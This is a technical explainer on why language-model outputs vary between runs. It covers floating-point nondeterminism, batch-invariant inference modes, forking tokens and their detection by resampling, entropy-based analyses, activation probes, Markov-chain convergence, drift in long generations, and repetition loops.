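Two runs produce different outputs if even one token flips, meaning that they choose different tokens at the same step. If the probability p of a flip is 0.05 percent per token, the probability of at least one flip is 5 percent over 100 tokens, 63 percent over 2,000 and more than 99 percent over 10,000. In practice, p varies between steps. It is almost zero at most of them, and most of the risk comes from a few steps where the top tokens are nearly tied.

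### How much the answers change

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the effect of server load alone. They ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K three times at temperature zero on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, sending eight requests at a time, 64 at a time, or all the problems at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points for either model, because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The score was therefore easy to predict from an earlier run, although the exact text often wasn't.

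Long chains of reasoning are less stable. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across these setups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. For length, they calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) |
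|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two models reason at length before answering, and Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. With so few problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 is fewer than three problems. On MATH500's 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. More than 90 percent of its MATH500 answers still differed somewhere between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. FP16, which keeps eleven binary digits, usually fell between the two.

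FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Averaging many sampled runs also gives a stable score. When Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 64 times at temperature 0.7 and averaged its AIME accuracy, the standard deviation across six setups was only 0.37 points in BF16. Rounding error can make greedy decoding pick different tokens on different servers when two tokens are nearly tied, but it changes the probabilities used in sampling only slightly, so the average over many runs barely moves.

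A server's choice of number format can change the output even on the same hardware. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the formats BF16 and FP16 in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* and found that 49 to 100 percent of prompts gave different greedy outputs, depending on the model and task. In one test with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, 59 of 100 outputs differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step the researchers examined.

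Again, different text often led to the same result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote token-for-token identical programs for only 26 percent of a set of coding problems, but the two versions gave the same pass-or-fail result for 98 percent. Results were less stable on GSM8K, where 19 percent of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. That is far more than Xin and colleagues saw when they changed the load, but their models were much larger and they did not change the number format.

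Du and colleagues also tried recomputing the logits in FP32 only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other, which happened in about 1 percent of steps. This raised the share of identical outputs by up to 36 percentage points and slowed generation by less than 4 percent. It stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, which limits its use on busy servers.

### Making a server repeatable

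The kernels that Thinking Machines Lab wrote keep the order of addition the same at every batch size. For attention, they split the earlier tokens into groups of a fixed size and let the number of groups vary, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always splits into three groups of 256 and one of 232. These kernels are slower. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

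Both vLLM and SGLang now offer such a mode, which users must switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the vLLM mode as a beta version and lists the models it has been tested on. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the SGLang mode also works above temperature zero if the user sets a seed. When the SGLang mode came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

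Deterministic inference can cause a larger slowdown on a shared server. In an example in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs a deterministic answer forces its whole batch through slower kernels and cuts throughput by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it uses fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. *CoRun* (2026) describes another approach, which pads batches to a repeatable shape.

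A deterministic mode may not cover every model or every way of processing a request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its use of stored results. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every test. SGLang's passed with one attention kernel. With another, only 3 of 384 pairs matched when the researchers compared generating a text token by token with feeding the finished text back in as a prompt. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations of server program and kernel produced mismatches in every type of test, though Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. A small difference in logits doesn't necessarily change the chosen token. The researchers' own server program, which has computer-checked proofs of repeatability, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

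Customers of commercial models cannot choose the kernels. Anthropic warns in its programming library's documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Some of its models don't let customers set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, according to the *Claude Platform* documentation, and Anthropic warns of a similar error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, in the *Claude Platform release notes*. Cohere, another AI company, lets customers set a seed. It promises in *Predictable Outputs* that repeated requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

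### Repeating a run and predicting one

Repeatable output lets a developer reproduce a fault, and lets an auditor with the same model, hardware and settings rerun a request and check a recorded answer token by token. It also helps with reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the two programs computed slightly different probabilities and nothing corrected for the mismatch, but it ran smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly.

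As with a fixed seed, though, someone still has to generate the text once before anyone can repeat it. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the 80 Feynman texts to one, and the lab learned which one by running the model. The result is also partly arbitrary, because a different fixed order of addition could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. For example, the system built by Xin and colleagues can produce different texts for the same prompt under two of its settings, because they group the additions differently, even though each text is repeatable.

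Knowing that a system is repeatable also doesn't help predict its output for a prompt that nobody has tried. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state, on the same model and deployment, get identical logits and tokens for as long as both runs continue. A server could meet this definition even if it always made the same mistake, or if its answer changed completely when a user added a full stop to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The extra token usually shifts the logits by much more than rounding does, so the new answer may diverge from the old one at the first point where the top two tokens have similar logits.

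## When the outcome of a run is decided

Two runs that diverge at one token often end with the same answer, as in Xin and colleagues' tests of server load. Most token choices affect only the wording, but a few determine the answer, so a forecast of a run depends on whether those few have already been made.

### An answer that depends on one word

Suppose a model gets this question: "A coat costs $80. The shop cuts the price by 25 percent and then by 10 more. What does it cost now?" The first cut brings the price to $60. The "10 more" could mean 10 percent, which makes the answer $54, or 10 dollars, which makes it $50. Suppose the model gives each answer in half of its runs.

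The outcome distribution at any point in a run is the set of probabilities of the final answers that the run can still reach from there. Here it starts at 50 percent for each answer. The table shows two of the choices that a run might make on the way:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability of the token | Chance of $54 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | After | 0.6 | 50% |
| (nothing yet) | First | 0.4 | 50% |
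| After the first cut, the coat costs $60. The second cut is 10 | percent | 0.5 | 95% |
| After the first cut, the coat costs $60. The second cut is 10 | dollars | 0.5 | 5% |

The opening word doesn't affect the answer. When the model writes "percent", the chance that the answer will be $54 rises from 50 to 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of runs, the model makes an arithmetic mistake or goes back and rereads the question. A token like this, whose choice substantially changes the distribution of outcomes, is called a forking token.

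The numbers on either side of a choice have to fit together. The chance of an answer before a token is the average of its chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

chance before = p(w₁) × chance after w₁ + p(w₂) × chance after w₂ + …

In the coat example, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. If a token raises the probability of an outcome, that probability must fall in some of the runs that took a different token.

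### Resampling a run at every token

Real outcome distributions are as hard to compute as any other probability over whole texts, so researchers estimate them by sampling. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a procedure called forking-paths analysis:

1. Generate one complete answer by greedy decoding. This is the base run. Record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position.
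2. At each position, take up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5 percent, and attach each of them in turn to the part of the base run that comes before it.
3. Sample 30 continuations from each of these beginnings.
4. Use a second language model to extract the final answer from every continuation.
5. Count the answers that follow each token, then average the counts, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This gives the outcome distribution at that position.
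6. Repeat for every position, and use a statistical test to find abrupt changes.

At the fork in the coat example, perhaps 28 of the 30 continuations from "percent" would end in $54, compared with two of the 30 from "dollars". The weighted average is still 50 percent. At the next position, every continuation starts from text that already contains "percent", so the estimate rises to around 95 percent.

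Bigelow and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. One question was to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first part of the base run, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", the first name of an actress born on June 19 of a different year, and almost all the probability shifted to Mia Sara. The probability of that answer was about 40 percent at the start of the run and nearly 100 percent at the end. Measuring the model's confidence only on the finished text would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

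Some forks occurred in unexpected places. In a problem about electricity use, for example, the model's likely answer depended on whether it opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

How often the test found at least one abrupt change depended on the task:

| Task | Base runs with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
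| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

In most of the runs without an abrupt change, one answer was by far the most likely from start to finish. For those questions, the prompt had practically determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and a few samples would have been enough to forecast it.

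A base run can also pass many forks and happen to take the usual branch at each. Bigelow and colleagues therefore estimated a survival rate, the chance that sampling gets through the whole text without drawing a token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. Average survival rates ranged from 13 percent on MMLU to 33 percent on AQuA. Each unusual branch had a low probability, but a run has many chances to take one.

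### Why large forks must be rare

The averaging rule limits how many large jumps a run can contain. Suppose that an answer starts with a probability s. By the end of the run, the probability is either 1 or 0, because the model has either given that answer or not. At each step the probability may go up or down, but the expected change is zero. For a process like this, the squared changes add up, on average over many runs, to

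s × (1 − s),

which is at most 0.25. The jump in the coat example has a squared size of 0.45² = 0.2025, so it uses up most of that total. Over many runs of one prompt, there can be at most 1.2 jumps of 45 points per run, or about six of 20 points. A text of a thousand tokens could have hundreds of uncertain choices, but nearly all of them would have to leave the chance of any given answer almost where it was.

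The rule also limits how much a likely token can change the chance of an answer. If a token has a probability of 99 percent, the distribution after it makes up 99 percent of the average before it, so the token can change that chance by only about one percentage point. Larger changes come from tokens whose alternatives had a substantial probability.

### Tokens that spoil a solution

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens at which a mathematical solution goes wrong. For each of seven small open models, they took one solution to each of 230 problems, sampled 64 continuations after every token, and counted how many reached the right answer. They call a token a cliff if this success rate falls after that token by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error.

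In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092. The prime factorization is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, but the model wrote 2, 2, 7, and then a second 7. Most continuations were right when started before the second 7 and wrong when started after it. The run ended with 22 instead of the correct answer, 25.

Some of the measured cliffs must be false alarms. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, 48 percent of the cliffs were at tokens to which the model had given a probability of more than 99 percent. Such a token can lower the true success rate by only about one percentage point, but a drop must be at least 18 points to count as a cliff. Even if the true success rate stays at 50 percent, estimating it from 64 samples per position will produce a false alarm every few hundred tokens, and many solutions are longer than that.

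A second experiment avoids this problem by using new samples. Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions that contained a cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, 60 percent of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23 percent of those from after it. The effect is large but comes from only 21 solutions. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the figures were 38 and 36 percent, from four solutions, which is no evidence of an effect.

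A run can recover even after a real drop in its success rate. While Qwen3-4B was solving a competition problem, its success rate fell from 69 to 34 percent at one token and later from 44 to 16 percent at another. Then the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. The rate rose to 80 percent, and the run ended with the right answer. The mistake it corrected was a miscalculated value of 443, and neither drop had occurred at that number. Across all seven models, about a third of the solutions with at least one cliff still ended correctly, although that figure includes the false alarms.

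### What it costs to find the forks

A forking-paths analysis has to write the rest of the text again and again from every position. For a run of T tokens with N continuations per position, Ko and colleagues calculate a total of

N × T × (T − 1) / 2

tokens, or roughly N × T²/2. With 64 continuations, a 500-token solution needs 8 million tokens and a 10,000-token solution needs 3.2 billion. Doubling the length quadruples the cost. The experiments by Ko and colleagues took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 chips, or about two and a half hours per solution.

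In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how many samples such an analysis needs. They used 100 questions from tinyMMLU, a small selection from the MMLU exam, and two models with 8 billion weights. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a DeepSeek model that reasons at length. The reference data had 200 samples for each alternative at each position and took 1.77 billion tokens to produce, or nearly 9 million for each run analysed.

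They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. An estimate of 60 and 40 percent, when the truth is 50 and 50, has a distance of 0.1. If each continuation is an independent draw, the error should shrink with the square root of the number of samples S:

error ∝ 1/√S.

For an answer with a true probability of 50 percent, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 samples, 3.5 with 200, and 1.8 with 800. In the measurements, each fourfold increase in samples divided the error by about 1.95, close to the theoretical factor of 2.

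The estimated outcome distribution changes sharply at almost every token when there are few samples, but with hundreds it is smooth except at a few forks. This weakens one conclusion of the GPT-3.5 experiments, which was that the model's path to an answer is rather chaotic. Those experiments used only 30 samples per alternative, so some of the apparent chaos was probably sampling noise. The large forks remained with more samples.

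Since neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, they can share their samples. *Forking Fast* presents a statistical model that first looks for abrupt changes and then averages over the stretches between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate as 3.3 times as many samples without it. It helped least where accuracy matters most. At the largest forks, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Testing fewer positions also blurs the forks: with 30 samples, the error near a fork was 0.07 when the researchers tested every fourth token and 0.16 when they tested every sixteenth, at which point they had effectively missed the fork. All of this comes from multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers. (An autonomous AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.)

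The main difficulty for forecasting is that the analysis starts from an existing run, so it explains only in hindsight where the answer was decided. Before a run starts, 200 complete samples would show that about half of all runs give $54 as the price of the coat, but no number of samples would show whether the next run will.

A forecaster could instead follow a run as it happens and sample continuations from the latest token. If 250 tokens remain, sampling 200 continuations takes about 50,000 tokens, while letting the run finish takes 250. The forecast is worth the extra computation only when many runs share the same beginning or when finishing has consequences, for example when an agent is about to delete files.

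### Uncertain tokens and decisive tokens

A way to look for forks that takes much less computation is to find the steps where the next-token distribution has high entropy. The model computes that distribution anyway, so no resampling is necessary. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B had written while solving competition mathematics problems. For about half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, which means that one candidate had nearly all the probability. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, which is about one bit if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

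Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". They found that many of the words with the highest average entropy, such as "however", "because" and "suppose", connect steps of an argument. They also varied the temperature separately for high-entropy tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at high-entropy steps hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at high-entropy steps gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. The model therefore benefits from variety at uncertain steps as a group. But Wang and colleagues did not resample answers token by token, as Bigelow and colleagues had, so their results don't show how many of those steps change the answer.

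The same group of tokens matters in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that led to right or wrong answers. Wang and colleagues restricted the adjustments to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, Qwen3-32B scored 11 percentage points higher with this method than with training on all tokens, and Qwen3-14B scored almost 5 points higher. Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training only on the other 80 percent made results much worse.

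Part of this follows from how training works. When a model has chosen a token with a probability of nearly 1, the adjustment to its logits is close to zero, because hardly any probability is left to add. Training on low-entropy tokens would therefore change the model little even if the answer depended on them. The experiment shows where training can change a model, but not necessarily where a finished model's runs diverge.

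A choice can have high entropy without affecting the answer. In the coat example, the choice between "After" and "First" has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the choice between "percent" and "dollars" has an entropy of 1 bit, so they would rank practically equal by entropy. We can distinguish them by measuring how much each reduces the uncertainty about the answer. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit before the choice between "percent" and "dollars" and 0.29 bits after it, whichever token the model chose. That choice therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.71 bits, while the choice of opening word doesn't reduce it at all.

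On average, a token cannot provide more information about the answer than its own entropy. A high-entropy token can therefore have a large effect on the answer, but its entropy doesn't make that likely. If a question has two possible answers, the tokens of a text together can provide at most 1 bit of information about the answer, however high their total entropy.

A rare token can also change the outcome at a step with low entropy. If a model has a 2 percent chance of abandoning its approach at a step, the entropy there is only 0.14 bits, but the answer may change completely in the runs where it does. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the least probable 1 percent of tokens with the 1 percent at the highest-entropy steps. The improbable tokens included many words that mark a change of direction, such as "But", "Wait"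 and "Alternatively", while the high-entropy ones were mostly line breaks and common terms such as "sqrt" and "times".

Wang and colleagues' result seems to contradict this because they averaged the entropy for each word and left out the rarer words, while the later comparison looked at individual tokens at the extremes. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found both words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" and fragments of formulas such as "frac" and "theta" among the tokens with high entropy. The training method *TreeAdv* (2026) branches runs at uncertain tokens, but it needed a list of exceptions for spaces, brackets and formatting commands, where a different choice rarely leads to a meaningful alternative.

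The most uncertain tokens also tend to lie close together, so several of them may belong to one decision. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tests another method that branches at high-entropy tokens. Its pass rate rose from 12.0 to 15.3 when the researchers required the branching points to be separated by at least 10 percent of the text's length.

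Tokens with low entropy can still contain information that the rest of the run depends on. Once a model has calculated that the coat costs $60 after the first cut, it will copy "60" into the next line with near certainty. That token does not decide the outcome, but the model could not calculate the second cut without it. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how well models answer from shortened versions of their own reasoning. Across six models, keeping the sentences with the highest or the lowest entropy worked no better overall than keeping random ones. Keeping individual tokens with low entropy did help in mathematical texts, because many of those tokens were digits.

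Uncertain tokens can still be useful places to branch. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) let a model write the first 2,048 tokens of a solution by greedy decoding. They then went back to the position where the model was least confident, sampled 32 continuations from there and took the most common answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 50 percent for one greedy run to 81.8 percent. Sampling 32 complete solutions from the start gave 80.1 percent and used more tokens. If the opening of the greedy run had already settled the answer, the continuations would mostly have repeated its mistakes. On these problems, where a solution typically ran to well over 10,000 tokens, the outcome was usually still undecided at the branching point.

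### Reading the outcome from inside the model

Sampling uses only the model's outputs. Anyone with the weights can also examine the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes to produce each next-token distribution. If these numbers already indicate how the text is likely to continue, a forecaster could estimate the outcome distribution from them without generating any continuations.

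In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that reason step by step. They estimated outcome distributions by forking-paths analysis and, according to their poster about the work, then trained linear probes to predict those distributions. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, much as a model computes a logit. Training adjusts the weights until the sum matches the known outcomes as closely as possible. Producing the training examples still requires resampling, but each later prediction takes almost no compute.

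Zur and colleagues also changed the activations, using difference-in-means vectors, to see whether this would change the outcome. To build such a vector for the coat problem, a researcher would average the activations from texts that lead to $54 and subtract the average from texts that lead to $50. Adding the vector to the activations during a run should make the model more likely to answer $54. They report a clear correlation between how uncertain the model was at a token and how easily they could steer it there. This fits the idea that a model's activations reflect the answers it could still reach, and that changing the activations has less effect once one answer is much more likely than the others.

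A correlation of this kind does not establish how well a probe would forecast a new run. To be useful, a probe has to predict better than simple guesses do. If 90 percent of a model's runs on a set of questions end in the answer "yes", a probe that is right 90 percent of the time is no more accurate than always guessing "yes". The probe should also predict better than a program that reads only the text so far. After "The second cut is 10 percent", for example, anyone can predict $54 without looking inside the model.

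Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have a rough plan before they speak, while language models may decide what to say as they go. Someone who meant to begin a story with "Billy woke up in a hotel" but said "hole" would correct the slip. A model that happened to sample "hole" might well write a story about a hole. The actress question is consistent with this suggestion, since the answer was undecided until the model wrote a name. In other runs, one answer dominated from the first token to the last. The model may have had a plan in those runs, or the question may have been so easy that every continuation led to the same answer.

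Whatever a model has prepared internally, its activations are calculated from the prompt and the tokens written so far, so they can't contain the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet. If the coat problem is undecided until the model writes "percent" or "dollars", a perfect probe at the start of the run would assign each answer a probability of 50 percent. The probe could make the 200 samples unnecessary, but it would predict the next run correctly only half the time.

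A plan helps a forecaster when it makes one outcome much more likely early in the run. Suppose the activations strongly favour one answer before the first token, but each token has a 0.05 percent chance of permanently diverting the run from that answer. The risk adds up over the run, as it does with flips caused by rounding, so the planned answer comes out in about 90 percent of 200-token runs but only 37 percent of 2,000-token runs.

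## Loops, drift and sensitivity in long generations

A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and what it has already written, so a single unusual token can affect thousands of later ones. In a long text, this feedback can weaken the prompt's influence, make the text unlike anything people would write, or cause the model to repeat one sentence over and over. It can also make two runs that differ only slightly diverge into unrelated texts. Most of these effects make a run harder to predict, but a run stuck in a loop is among the easiest to predict.

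### Generation as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a model has two tokens, A and B, and can see only the latest one. After A, it writes A again with probability 0.9. After B, it writes B again with probability 0.8. If the text starts with A, the token ten steps later is an A in 67.6 percent of runs. If the text starts with B, the figure is 64.8 percent. Both figures approach two thirds as the text gets longer, so the first token matters less and less. The chain's stationary distribution is two thirds A and one third B, which means that if one token has these probabilities, the next token does too.

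*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) extends this to real models by treating the whole context as the state. A model can read at most K tokens at once, which is its context window. Each step adds one token to the context until the window is full, and after that each new token pushes out the oldest one. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the state 011 can lead only to 110 or 111.

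The softmax function gives every token a positive probability. The model can therefore get from any full context to any other in exactly K steps by writing the new context token by token, however unlikely that is. Zekri and colleagues use this to prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution and approaches it from every prompt. If the model wrote for long enough, the frequency of every phrase would settle at a value that depends on the model and the temperature but not on the prompt.

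They also limit how far the chain can still be from that distribution after n tokens, for n of at least K:

|P(context j after n tokens, starting from context i) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here π(j) is the long-run probability of context j, and ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete window lengths in n tokens. The constant ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full context to any other in K steps. In the example with A and B, K is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the bound after ten steps is 0.8⁹, or 0.134, while the true difference is at most 0.019.

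To illustrate the theorem, Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-style model with a context window of three tokens on a sequence of 40 binary digits. The chain took about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached that distribution after a million steps. Moving between some contexts requires improbable tokens, which a low temperature makes far rarer. If one of two tokens has a probability of 1 percent at temperature 1, its probability at 0.2 is about 1 in 9.5 billion.

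### Why the theorem does not forecast real outputs

For a real model, the bound is too weak to be useful. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K, there are V^K full contexts. From any starting context, the probabilities of all the contexts possible K steps later add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/V^K. For 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, that ceiling is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. The bound would stay practically equal to 1 until the model had written about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows of text, and a bound of 1 rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three real models, apparently with ε set to 10⁻⁶. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε could not be that large even for a window of two.

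A weak bound doesn't prove that convergence is slow. A real model's output might stop depending on the prompt much sooner than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't show when. The prompt also stays in the context window until later tokens push it out. Many current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and most runs end long before filling them.

Because real runs end, their long-run distribution contains no information about the text except that it eventually stops. Suppose we add a "finished" state, which the chain enters when the model draws the stop token and never leaves. The stationary distribution then gives this state a probability of one.

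Truncation can break the theorem's main assumption by giving some tokens a probability of zero. In the two-token model, top-p sampling with p = 0.75 discards B after A, because A alone has enough probability, and likewise discards A after B. The text then repeats its first token forever, so the chain has more than one stationary distribution and the prompt determines the whole text.

### How small errors add up

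A model's probabilities always differ somewhat from the frequencies in human writing. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the difference. Suppose human writers choose equally often between two words, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.029 bits.

This is the average extra surprise for a reader who expects the model's probabilities when the text comes from a human.

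The probability of a text is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The divergence for a whole text is therefore the sum of the expected divergences at each step:

KL(whole text) = Σₜ E[KL(human next token, model's next token, given the first t − 1 tokens)].

E denotes an average over the beginnings that human writers produce. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total never falls as the text gets longer. If each of 1,000 steps resembled the choice between the two words, the total would be 29.4 bits. A typical human text would then be about 700 million times as probable under the human distribution as under the model's.

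None of those 1,000 choices has to be a mistake. In 100 of them, a human would use the first word about 50 times and the model about 60 times, each with a standard deviation of about five. The difference becomes more noticeable as the number of choices grows. This accumulated divergence makes the model's long texts statistically different from human ones, but not necessarily worse.

The total divergence also limits how wrong a forecast based on human text could be. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms. For the two words, this limit is 32 percentage points after ten steps and more than 100 points after 100 steps, when it no longer rules anything out.

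### Training on human text and continuing one's own

During training, a language model predicts each token from the document's actual earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. If the document contains "She poured the tea" and the model gives some probability to "gravel" instead of "tea", training lowers that probability, and the model predicts the next token from "She poured the tea". When the model generates text, its predictions depend on the tokens it has already sampled, so if it samples "gravel", it continues from "She poured the gravel".

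The KL divergence in the previous example averages over beginnings that humans wrote, as training does. For generated text, we need the divergence in the other direction, averaged over beginnings that the model wrote, and this can be very different. Suppose that at each position a model puts 1 percent of its probability on tokens that no human would write there, and is otherwise perfect. Its error on human text is only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits per token. But 63 percent of its 100-token texts will contain at least one such token, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the human probability of those texts is zero.

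Text that contains a model's own errors is also rare in the training data, so the model has had little training in continuing it. Its predictions may be worse after an error, which makes another error more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes it as the growth of small errors in a system that receives its own output as input.

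Researchers can look for drift by tracking the entropy of the next-token distribution as a text gets longer. In human text, entropy per token stays roughly constant. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that it rises in text generated by GPT-2 and by an LSTM, an older type of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, averaging over 5,000 generated samples, and found that entropy still rose. When the models continued Wikipedia articles or short stories, it rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones.

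These results seem to conflict with the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found that the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on. This is possibly because they sampled with top-p 0.9, which discards the improbable tokens most likely to push a text off course, and included post-trained models, which have narrower distributions. Feedback can evidently widen or narrow the range of plausible continuations depending on the conditions, so long texts do not always become more random.

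Later training with reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch, because the model learns from answers it generated itself and so practices continuing its own text, including its mistakes. Reasoning models can write "But wait" and correct a calculation, so one mistake doesn't have to lead to more, although uncorrected errors can still ruin a long task.

### How a loop takes hold

Narrowing can go so far that a model repeats the same words until it reaches the length limit. An attractor is a pattern that generation tends to enter and stay in, and a repeated phrase is the simplest example. Farid studied such loops in two small open models, GPT-2 small (released in 2019) and Pythia-160M (160 million weights). He gave each model 40 prompts and generated 320 tokens per prompt by greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. The repeated passages in GPT-2's texts were 4 to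 53 tokens long.

He then sampled 200-token texts at various temperatures, three for each prompt. The table shows how many ended in a loop:

| Temperature | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.7 | at most 6% | at most 6% |
| 0.9 and above | 0% | 0% |

To leave a loop, the software has to draw a token other than the one that continues it. The chance of this depends on the logit gap Δ, which is the logit of the loop's token minus that of a competing token. With temperature T, the probability of staying in the loop for one more step is

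1 / (1 + e^(−Δ₁/T) + e^(−Δ₂/T) + …),

with one term for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps of one repetition, or cycle, gives the chance of completing the cycle. The rest is the escape probability. At low temperatures, it is approximately

m × e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of exits with that gap.

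Suppose a cycle has one realistic exit, with a logit gap of 3. At temperature 1, the run escapes in 4.7 percent of cycles, so it takes 21 cycles on average. At temperature 0.5, it takes about 400 cycles on average, and at 0.3 about 22,000. If the repeated sentence is 20 tokens long, the average at 0.3 is 440,000 tokens, so a run with a normal length limit will almost certainly reach that limit while still in the loop.

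The formula has the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates a reaction's rate to the temperature and to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. Farid compared the gaps he measured directly with those he inferred from how escape probabilities changed with temperature. The median difference was 6.9 percent for 22 loops in GPT-2 and 5.7 percent for 21 in Pythia-160M. A close match is expected because the formula follows almost directly from the softmax function. Measurements of how the gap changes while the loop runs are more informative.

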